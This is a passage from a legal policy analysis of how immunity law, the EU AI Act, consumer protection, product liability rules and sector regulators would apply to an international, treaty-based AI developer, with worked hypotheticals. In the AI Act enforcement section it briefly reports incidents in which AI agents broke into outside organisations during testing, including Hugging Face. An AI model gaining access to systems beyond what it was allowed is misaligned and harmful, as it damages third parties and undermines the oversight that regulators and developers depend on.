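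A patient in Kenya who sued in the US would have more difficulty. She could argue that the developer trained a faulty model in an American data centre and that the wrong answer came from a computer there. This argument is stronger than the one about the IFC's loan, because the developer made the faulty product itself, whereas another company built and ran the power plant. But the hospital, the patient and the injury would all be in Kenya, and a court might well decide that the core of her claim was there too.

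The founding treaty could try to exclude such lawsuits by giving the developer complete immunity. Perkins and Pei, whose law firm defended a development bank's immunity in the earlier leading case, doubt that this would be enough. American courts don't automatically enforce every treaty, so Congress might also have to pass a law. The 1945 statute already allows the executive branch to withdraw or limit an organisation's immunity. Unless Congress changed that rule for the developer, an American president could expose it to lawsuits without asking the other members. This would give the president considerable power over the project, which under MacAskill's draft would have half its computing capacity in the US.

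### Waite and Kennedy: whether there is another remedy

European courts have considered how an international organisation's immunity affects the people who sue it. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, began working at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, in 1977, employed by outside companies that supplied them to the agency. When the arrangement ended in 1990, they sued the agency in a German labour court, arguing that a German law on temporary workers had made them the agency's employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts dismissed the case.

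The two men then argued that Germany had denied them their right to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed in *Case of Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). It accepted that immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments, but held that countries cannot escape their human rights duties by handing a task to an organisation. An important factor was whether the claimants had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The court found that they did, because they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or sought damages from the companies that had hired them out.

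In practice, this test has left immunity in place. Henquet (2022), in *The third-party liability of international organisations*, identified nine cases in which the European Court of Human Rights considered an organisation's immunity, and the court upheld it in all nine. The claimants had another remedy in every case but one, which was brought by relatives of Srebrenica genocide victims over the UN's failure to protect the victims. Henquet considers that case unusual, partly because it involved the priority of the UN Charter. He adds that lower Dutch courts have quite often put access to a court ahead of immunity when claimants had no other remedy.

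An AI developer's customers would fit this test less easily than its staff. A patient, for example, could not use a staff appeals board. If a hospital bought the service, a court might decide that she could reasonably sue the hospital instead, much as the programmers could sue the companies that employed them. But a hospital that used the service exactly as instructed might not be at fault, and her claim would then fail even though the model caused the harm. Someone who followed bad advice from the developer's own chatbot would have no local company to sue. The developer would be safer if its treaty created an independent tribunal for claims by users and other injured people.

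The test would not help a national regulator, such as a medicines agency, overcome the developer's immunity, because the right to a court belongs to people and companies with claims of their own.

### How the developer's legal form changes the answer

The treaty's drafters could give the developer full immunity, waive immunity for its commercial dealings, or have an ordinary company sell its models. The company might belong to the member states or work under contract for the treaty body.

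Suppose a hospital in the Netherlands, a member state, buys remote access to the scan-reading model. The model misses a tumour in a 34-year-old woman, who wants compensation. The Dutch regulator asks for the model's test results for patients under 40 and later tries to impose a fine.

| | Treaty body with full immunity | Treaty body with a commercial waiver | Company under national law |
|---|---|---|---|
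| Does Dutch law apply to the seller? | Disputed, unless the treaty settles it | Probably for sales, but the treaty should settle it | Yes |
| Can the patient sue the seller? | No, but she may be able to sue the hospital or use a claims tribunal | Yes, if the waiver covers people who are not customers | Yes, as she could sue any other supplier |
| Can the regulator demand the test results? | It can ask, and the developer can refuse | Only if the waiver covers regulators as well as lawsuits | Yes, if the company holds them and the treaty body's immunity does not protect them |
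| Can anyone collect a fine or damages? | Only if the developer agrees to pay | Only if the waiver also covers seizing assets | Yes, from the company's assets in the country and sometimes from those abroad |

Full immunity would probably follow the UN's 1946 convention, which protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it waives immunity in a particular case. Even then, nobody can seize its assets. The Dutch government could raise the missed tumour on the developer's board or use any right to arbitration in the treaty. Its regulator could also stop the hospital from using the service. The patient would depend on the hospital, the developer's goodwill or a tribunal.

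A waiver would help only as far as its wording allowed. The European Space Agency's governing council had a duty to waive immunity where it would otherwise impede justice and where a waiver would not harm the agency's interests, but it refused when Waite and Kennedy asked for one. An AI treaty that left the decision to the developer's board could easily produce the same result, so the waiver would need to apply in advance to all commercial dealings. A waiver limited to contract disputes would protect a hospital that paid for the service but not a patient whose tumour the service missed, so the wording would also need to mention injured people who had bought nothing. It would need to mention orders from regulators and the seizure of assets such as customers' payments as well.

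A waiver of immunity would not determine which law the developer had to follow. The agreement that set up the Darmstadt centre separately applied German law to the activities of the agency's predecessor there, subject to the predecessor's immunities. An AI treaty could similarly apply the law of the customer's country to every sale and waive immunity for claims under that law.

Regulators would have the clearest authority over a developer set up as a company, since it would have to follow the law wherever it sold the model. If member states owned the company, it might try to claim part of their immunity, but American law generally denies foreign governments immunity for commercial acts, which would normally include selling access to a model. A country that licensed the company's operations could gain extra influence over it, as the US did by licensing Intelsat's satellites after it was privatised.

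If the company only sold what a treaty body had built, the regulator could fine it or stop its sales, but the company might be unable to correct the model or even explain the fault. The treaty body's immunity could also protect documents and data held by the company. The UN claims that its own documents and data are beyond the reach of national authorities "wherever located and by whomsoever held", including when a supplier has them. If an AI treaty copied those words, the company could refuse to hand over test results by arguing that they belonged to the treaty body. A local operator with licensed weights might use the same argument to refuse an inspection of its copy, and the regulator would then lose much of the control that licensing would otherwise give it.

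The drafters could avoid this by limiting immunity to what the developer needs for building models. Immunity would cover its training sites and its master copy of the weights, but not the copies supplied to customers or the test results for those copies. A separate company with enough money or insurance to pay claims would sell access and follow national law. The treaty body would have to give this company the test results and correct faults within a fixed time, because otherwise the company could not carry out the regulator's orders.

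## Whether the EU AI Act would cover the developer's models

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is clearer than the GDPR about international organisations, but its wording is still open to interpretation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes.

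The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. As the European Commission explains, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The chatbot that a customer uses is a system, and the trained network inside it is a model. EU officials supervise models, while authorities in each EU country supervise most systems.

### The developer as a provider

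The Act puts its duties for models on the provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, company or "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. An organisation created by treaty easily fits this definition. The European Commission also describes the Act as applying to "both public and private actors inside and outside the EU".

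Who counts as the provider could depend on the name under which the model is sold. If a separate company sold the model under its own name, the company would be the provider, because it would have had the model developed, but if it used the treaty body's name, the treaty body would probably remain the provider. Drafters who wanted a provider without immunity would therefore need to have the company sell the model under its own name.

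The provider must also place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". It doesn't matter where the provider is based. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions downloads and remote access as ways to do this. Under the same recital, a provider that sells only a chatbot has also placed the model inside it on the market.

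A developer that gave the model only to member states' public hospitals, free of charge, could argue that it was sharing common property rather than trading. Under the Commission's general guide to product law, non-profit organisations can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product. Continuous service to hundreds of hospitals would probably count as commercial activity, but a single transfer to a research ministry might not.

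The developer could also sell only outside the EU. The Act would still cover a Swiss company that built a recruitment tool on the model and used it to assess job applicants for a firm in Milan, because the Act applies to foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. That rule doesn't mention providers of models, so the developer itself might have no duties.

### Which exclusions could apply

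The Act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The narrow scientific systems that Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to produce at first might qualify, but a general-purpose model that banks also use would not. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An international developer might keep its strongest models at that stage for years, but each model would lose this exclusion on release.

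The national security exclusion covers AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the developer sold one system to an army and another to hospitals, only the army's would be exempt. The developer might have a stronger case under another sentence in the same paragraph of the Act, which protects EU countries' powers over national security whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. Germany, for example, could say that it had entrusted the developer with keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and hostile states.

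The national security argument might cover how the developer protects its model weights, but it would hardly cover the sale of a model to a bank. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a country cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

Article 2(4) is the only exclusion that mentions international organisations. It exempts them only if they use AI systems under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, and provide adequate safeguards for people's rights. Interpol, for example, might rely on this exemption when working with the Spanish police to find a suspect.

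The paragraph describes the exempted international organisations as "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1". If the Act never covered international organisations, they would not need an exemption, and there would be no reason to make it conditional on safeguards. The paragraph also groups them with foreign public authorities, as the GDPR groups them with foreign countries, but here both groups are within the Act's scope unless the exemption applies.

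The developer could answer that paragraph 4 concerns organisations that use AI, such as police bodies, not organisations that sell it. Lawmakers may have added the paragraph to reassure Interpol without deciding anything about other organisations. Courts also try to read EU law consistently with international law, and the Commission treats international organisations as outside the GDPR.

The first reading is stronger. The GDPR has no partial exemption for international organisations, so the Commission did not have to account for one. The Act's definition of a provider is also broad enough to include a treaty body even without paragraph 4. The contrary reading relies mostly on immunity, which affects only enforcement.

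### The duties and the developer's secrecy

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is a hundred times higher, so the presumption would cover any model above it. MAGIC's suggested threshold is a tenth of the EU's, so the Act would not presume systemic risk for its smallest models, although the Commission could still designate them.

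The table sets out the main duties and how far each would conflict with the developer's wish to keep its methods secret.

| Duty | Conflict with secrecy |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and tests, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request (Article 53) | Serious. It could help a rival or a spy to copy the model. |
| Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do (Article 53) | Small. Customers need most of this anyway. |
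| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Small. |
| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | Serious if member states supplied confidential data. |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it (Article 54) | Moderate. The representative must keep a copy of the documentation. |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Small for the tests themselves, larger if officials ask for the results. |
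| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Moderate. A report could reveal a weakness before the developer has corrected it. |
| Protect the model and the buildings that house it (Article 55) | None. The developer would want to do this anyway. |

The documentation would cause the most trouble because every extra copy gives thieves another target, even though officials must keep it confidential. The developer could offer to let officials read the most sensitive parts on its premises, as the draft clause for a divided system does. The Act doesn't guarantee that arrangement, so the developer would need the Commission's agreement.

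The public summary of training content is harder to reconcile with secrecy because restricting who reads it would defeat its purpose. If the developer had trained a model on hospital records from Germany and intelligence reports from the US, a summary could describe the hospital records in general terms, but the US government might object to any mention of the intelligence reports.

Publishing the model's weights would not remove these duties. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the duties in Article 53, but not if the models have systemic risk.

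### What the Commission can do about a model

Under Article 88, only the Commission can supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. An authority in an EU country can ask the Commission to act.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators may ask for remote access to the model and its source code. The Commission has drafted detailed rules on selecting the experts and on proceedings for fines, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

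The Commission can then request three kinds of measure, which *Article 93* lists in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. It may request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk to the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes any of these requests, the AI Office can hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

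A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The maximum fine for a treaty body would depend on what counts as turnover. Suppose the developer receives €2 billion a year from sales and €18 billion from member states. At 3% of turnover, the maximum would be €60 million if only sales counted and €600 million if contributions counted too. If it gave its models away and contributions didn't count, the maximum would be €15 million, less than 0.1% of its contributions.

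If immunity prevented the Commission from collecting the fine, the Commission would have little left except persuasion and action against firms in the EU.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked providers that had not published summaries of their training data to be more open.

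Some of the requests followed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into real organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) added that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

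On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, it does not appear to have done any of these things or fined a model provider. Nobody yet knows how a recall of a major model would work in practice.

The investigations have also exposed a dispute over whether the Act applies before a model is released, which would matter greatly for an international developer. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Some lawyers argue that the Act excludes research and testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus, because the Act is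 a product law built around placing things on the market.

On the Commission's reading, the AI Office could question the developer about a model still in training, at least if the developer planned to sell it in the EU. On the other reading, the Office would have to wait for the release decision, which would be too late to address any danger that arose during training. The exception for real-world testing might cover an agent that escaped into other people's computers, but a developer could argue that it had meant to test the agent in isolation.

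The Commission also relies on providers to report their own problems. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May. A treaty body with secret facilities would be at least as hard for outsiders to monitor as OpenAI.

### What authorities in EU countries can do about a system

Each EU country has one or more market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU law. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities supervise AI systems and the AI Office supervises models. The Omnibus changed part of this division. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 75*, the AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

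The AI Office would therefore supervise the developer's own chatbot. If the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to teenagers in Portugal, the Portuguese authority could send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office would have to take the utmost account of the request, but could take up to four months to tell the authority whether it would use its powers.

National authorities remain responsible for several areas even when the developer builds the whole system, including medical devices and other regulated products, safety systems in water and electricity networks, and AI that assists judges. The financial supervisor is normally responsible for AI that banks supply or use in their financial services.

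High-risk systems include many medical devices and tools for assessing loans or job applications. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers of these systems to give authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. Authorities can also see source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If an authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

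*Article 79*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets out what an authority does when it suspects that a system is dangerous. The authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, a safeguard clause lets the authority ban or restrict the system in its own country, and the authority must notify the Commission and the other EU countries.

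Once a country gives notification that it has banned an AI system, the other EU countries and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified. If anyone objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the notification whether the ban is justified. According to Springlex, a site that reproduces EU laws, every EU country must restrict the system if the Commission supports the ban. Otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it.

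Under *Article 82*, in RGPD's copy of the Act, an authority can require a company to remove a risk that its high-risk system poses to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, even if the system complies with the Act. This rule would help if a scan-reading tool had passed every required test but missed tumours in younger patients.

These powers have limited use for now. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products. Until then, an authority worried about a scan-reading tool would rely on the EU's existing medical device law. It may still rely mainly on that law afterwards, because procedures in product laws take precedence over the Act's where they offer equivalent protection.

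The table compares who could block what under the Act, once all its rules apply.

| What someone supplies | Who could block it under the Act | What would remain available |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | The Commission, for the whole EU | Nothing, if the developer complied |
| The developer's own chatbot | The AI Office | The model, and other companies' products built on it |
| The developer's own scan-reading tool | The medical device authority in each country | The model and its other uses |
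| A recruitment tool that a local company built on the model | The market surveillance authority in each country | The model and its other uses |

An EU country therefore has no general power under the Act to block a general-purpose model. It also cannot easily pass its own law to do so, because the Act is meant to stop EU countries from restricting AI except where the Act allows it. However, countries can pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, so Germany could ban employers from using the model to decide whom to dismiss. Countries also keep their national security powers, which could support a ban on the model in defence ministries or power stations. The Act leaves other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety in place.

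EU countries have thus already accepted something close to letting a common body decide alone about models. A supporter of national approval could object that Portugal has lost its veto even before an international developer exists. But Portugal helps make EU law, and its citizens can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which they couldn't do with the board of a treaty body that has legal immunity.

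### Whether the treaty could override the Act

The treaty creating the developer could provide that its own approval replaces all others. The effect of such a clause in Europe would depend largely on whether the EU itself had joined the treaty.

If the EU had joined the treaty, it would bind the EU's institutions and all 27 EU countries, including those that had not joined individually. Such treaties rank above ordinary EU laws, including the AI Act, but below the EU's founding treaties and fundamental rights. In a conflict, courts first try to interpret the EU law consistently with the treaty. If they can't, the treaty prevails, as long as the relevant clause is clear and unconditional enough for a court to apply. A clause barring parties from requiring further approval of a released model could pass this test, but a promise to cooperate on market access would not.

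*Kadi* (2008) is the leading case on the limits. After the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, the EU passed a regulation freezing his assets. Nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a proper chance to answer it. The Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him. It held that no international agreement, including the UN Charter, could set aside the fundamental rights on which the EU is founded.

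The court can also examine a treaty before the EU joins, if an EU country or institution asks. In 2014 it blocked a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 it accepted an investment tribunal in a trade agreement with Canada, partly because the tribunal could not question the EU's chosen level of public protection. The court might therefore reject an AI treaty that let a panel of experts overturn the EU's safety restrictions.

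In MacAskill's draft, Germany and the Netherlands would be founding members, but the EU would only be invited to join. If the EU declined, the treaty would not bind it. EU law protects some treaties that countries made before they joined the EU, but not new ones, so German and Dutch authorities would still have to apply the AI Act.

Germany and the Netherlands might not be allowed to agree to such a clause. Only the EU may make an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. The Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2002, and against the Netherlands in 2007, because their aviation agreements with the US included commitments on matters that EU rules already covered, such as computer booking systems. A promise to admit AI models to the market would deal with much the same matters as the AI Act.

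If the two governments signed anyway, they would have conflicting duties. The US could insist that they comply with the treaty, since a country cannot normally excuse breaking a treaty by pointing to obligations that the other party never accepted. The Commission could take them to court for not applying the Act, and the court could eventually impose fines. The simplest solution would be a treaty clause giving EU law priority for models supplied in the EU. The US might refuse, because the clause would let two founders avoid decisions that bound everyone else.

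The EU could also amend the Act to exempt the developer. Its lawmakers adopted the Omnibus within eight months of the Commission's proposal, so they could pass an exemption fairly quickly if they wanted one.

### A conflict over the nudification ban

One of the Act's newest rules shows how these possibilities would differ. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may sell a system only if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection.

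Suppose the developer's board releases an image model after finding no danger that crosses borders. The treaty bars members from restricting released models except for national security. A Dutch company builds a photo-editing app on the model, and a woman in Utrecht discovers that a colleague used it to make a realistic nude image of her. The developer's own chatbot also makes such images.

The Dutch authority can act against the app. If it orders the company on 1 March 2027 to correct the app, the company has until 22 March at the latest to do so. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the app on 23 March and notify the other national authorities. For banned practices they have only 30 days to object, so the ban would count as justified after 22 April if nobody did. If anyone objected, the Commission would have to decide by 22 May.

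The AI Office would deal with the chatbot. It can impose fines, and *Article 75c* also allows periodic penalty payments to compel a provider to act. It would have to notify the Dutch authority before restricting the chatbot in the Netherlands. Neither body could use the ban against the model itself, because the ban covers only systems. Dutch hospitals could therefore keep using the model for other purposes. The developer could probably keep its chatbot on sale by adding a filter for European users.

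If the board refused to add one, the answer would depend on who had signed the treaty. If only Germany and the Netherlands were members, the ban would apply in full, and the Dutch government would break its promise to the developer. Germany might feel obliged by the same promise to object to the Dutch ban on the app. The Commission would then decide, and if it sided with the Dutch authority, Germany would have to restrict the app too.

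If the EU had joined, the treaty clause would rank above the ban, but the woman could argue that the clause violated her rights to dignity and private life. *Kadi* would help her only partly, because in that case the EU itself had harmed someone, whereas here it would be failing to stop a colleague from harming her. Governments must protect people against serious abuse but can often choose how, so a court might accept the clause if Dutch criminal law still punished the colleague. It would be less likely to accept a clause that also protected systems producing images of child abuse.

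Such a treaty could more easily displace other parts of the Act. For example, a clearly worded exemption from the duty to publish a summary of training content would probably stand, because it would be hard to argue that the EU's founding treaties or fundamental rights require the developer to publish one.

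## What consumer protection and sector regulators could do through local firms

Firms that resell access to the developer's models, build tools on them or use them have to follow national law, whatever immunity the developer has. Regulators can inspect these firms, fine them and order them to stop.

Regulators can also influence the developer by putting pressure on these firms. If a regulator keeps a tool out of hospitals until it works on older scanners, the firm that makes the tool will ask the developer for a better model. The developer may agree in order to keep the customer, but it has no legal duty to. When the developer deals directly with the public, the regulator may have no local firm to put pressure on, except perhaps an app store or a payment company.

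### Rules against unfair and deceptive practices

Most countries ban businesses from misleading consumers or treating them unfairly, whatever the business sells. In the US, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither test is limited to particular products, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can apply both to AI products without a new law.

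The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in summer 2026. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each 50-page demand covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. A consumer regulator may therefore be able to influence how a company builds a model as well as how it advertises one.

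Both companies are private American businesses, but the FTC's authority over a treaty organisation is much less certain. The FTC Act covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations" and doesn't mention international organisations. It counts an association as a corporation only if the association does business for its own profit or that of its members. A developer that paid profits to the countries and companies invested in it might qualify, while a research body that gave away its results probably would not. The member states could also cite a 1990 D.C. Circuit decision that a US state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the Act. That argument looks weak for an organisation that sells chatbot subscriptions, but no court seems to have decided this.

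Even if the Act applied, the developer could probably ignore a demand for documents, because the 1945 US statute on international organisations makes their archives inviolable. An American reseller would have to comply, but it could hand over only the documents it had.

The FTC has already penalised a company for how it used AI supplied by others. In a December 2023 settlement, it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had obtained its system through two vendors and had not checked its accuracy, and the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The case rested on what Rite Aid had done in its shops, so the FTC didn't need authority over the vendors. It could act in the same way against an American company that used the developer's model carelessly.

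EU consumer law may apply to the developer more readily than the FTC Act. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that a German public health insurance fund was a "trader" when it gave its members misleading information, even though it was a public body serving the general interest. A treaty body that sold a chatbot to the public could also be a trader, subject to its immunity. These rules would help less with a tool that a hospital buys, because a hospital is not a consumer under EU law.

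### The EU's new rules on defective products

A patient injured by a faulty tool needs compensation, which an order against misleading advertising wouldn't give her. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles her to it if she shows that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

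The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Germany's parliament passed the national version in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). It will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

Software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* points to a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The German bill covered software regardless of how a company supplies it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime*, so a developer could not avoid liability just by keeping the model in its own data centres.

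The firm that makes the finished tool is liable for all of it, including any faulty model it built in. The developer is also liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the developer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from whoever imported the product or component, and from the developer's authorised representative. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The representative required by the AI Act seems to fit that definition. A European patient could then sue someone who has no immunity, although the developer might struggle to find a representative unless it promised to cover their losses.

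These substitutes are liable only if the developer is based outside the EU. If its headquarters were in The Hague, the importer and the representative would no longer be liable, even if nobody could sue the developer. A patient could still claim from the firm that made the tool, but a teenager harmed by the developer's own chatbot might have nobody to claim from. Distributors could avoid liability by naming the developer, because they are liable only if they can identify neither a responsible firm in the EU nor their own supplier.

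The directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody can be held liable, but doesn't require them to. The directive covers only death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It wouldn't compensate someone who was wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty model.

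If the developer published a model's weights free of charge and outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to that release. A company that built the free model into a tool and sold it would still be liable for the tool.

Regulators can indirectly help injured people win their claims. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it has to consider any recall or similar action by an authority. If a medical device authority had recalled a tool because it missed tumours, a patient whose tumour the tool missed would have a stronger claim.

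### What sector regulators approve

Sector regulators can act before anyone is hurt. They examine the developer's model mostly through the product or business they regulate, as the table shows.

| Sector | What the regulator approves | How far it examines the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A tool with a stated medical purpose, before sale | It asks the toolmaker for a description of the model and for test results, but does not approve the model for other uses |
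| Finance | The bank, through its licence, and usually not each tool | It asks whether the bank has tested the model; EU supervisors can also inspect a few critical technology suppliers |
| Road vehicles | In the EU, a type of vehicle before sale; in California, a company's driverless service | It looks mainly at how the vehicle behaves and how the company manages safety |

In both American and European law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A general-purpose model that can read scans is not a medical device if the developer sells it for general use. A software firm that offers the model to hospitals for diagnosis becomes the maker of a medical device and takes on the legal duties that come with that. The developer could therefore avoid medical regulation by stating that the model is not for medical use, and leave its customers to get approval.

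Bank supervisors have long dealt with software whose workings they cannot inspect. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator told banks to check the models they bought from vendors, even if a vendor kept its methods secret. A bank could compare the results with those of other models, or change one input at a time and see how the output changed. It also needed a plan for losing access to the model, which a bank with only one possible supplier would find hard to write.

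American lenders must also be able to tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision. If a bank can't explain why the model gave someone a low score, it can't lawfully use the score to reject her, however accurate the model is. This rule restricts the model's use even if the regulator knows nothing about how the developer trained it.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, EU supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, demand information from it and inspect it. Banks may keep using a critical supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of a critical supplier's service. An international developer set up by treaty could dispute whether it counts as a supplier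 under this law, and its immunity might keep inspectors out of its data centres, but banks would still have to obey an order to stop using its model.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their road vehicles meet safety standards. The federal government doesn't approve new models before sale, but its regulator can order a recall if vehicles don't meet the standards. States decide who may drive on their roads, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to companies that operate driverless cars.

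### California's freeway ban on Waymo

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of its cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo replied that no injuries or collisions had occurred in the construction site incidents, and that it was working with officials to resume service.

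*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the DMV added the freeway ban to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing. The DMV relied on what the cars had done, without needing to find the fault in the driving software or tell Waymo how to correct it. Waymo could still operate on city streets, but the ban applied to all of its cars in the state, including those that had never entered a construction zone.

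The regulator's order covered only California, but it prompted Waymo to stop freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A member state could impose the same kind of condition on a local taxi company whose cars ran on the international developer's model. The regulator would need only the company's permit and evidence from the road. The company would be in a much worse position than Waymo, which can correct its own software, because it would have to wait for the developer to make the correction.

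### One triage tool in three countries

Suppose a firm in Munich makes a triage tool for hospital emergency departments and sells it in the US, Germany and Kenya. The tool sends each head scan to the developer's model by remote access and moves patients with suspected bleeding in the brain to the front of the radiologist's queue. The developer is based outside the EU and has immunity.

| | United States | Germany | Kenya |
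|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the tool | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A notified body, which is a certification organisation that the authorities supervise | The Pharmacy and Poisons Board |
| What the regulator needs from the developer | The model's version and training, test results for different patients and scanners, and plans for updates | Much the same, with evidence that the Munich firm can control changes to the model | Results on the scanners that Kenyan hospitals use, and a promise to report faults found elsewhere |
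| Who pays if the tool harms a patient | The firm or the hospital, and possibly the developer | The firm, or the developer's representative in the EU | The hospital or the firm, if the patient can prove carelessness |

The FDA would probably compare the Munich firm's tool with triage software it has already authorised. It created this category in 2018, when it authorised a program that alerts specialists to possible strokes. The developer might refuse to show the Munich firm how it had trained the model, but the FDA lets a supplier submit confidential details in a master file, which the device maker can cite without reading. The developer would still have to agree to submit one, because it is a treaty body and the FDA cannot compel it.

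An injured American patient could sue the Munich firm under state law, since the FDA's clearance of this kind of device usually does not bar such claims. In some states she might have to prove negligence, because courts disagree about whether software is a product. The commercial exception to immunity might also let her sue the developer.

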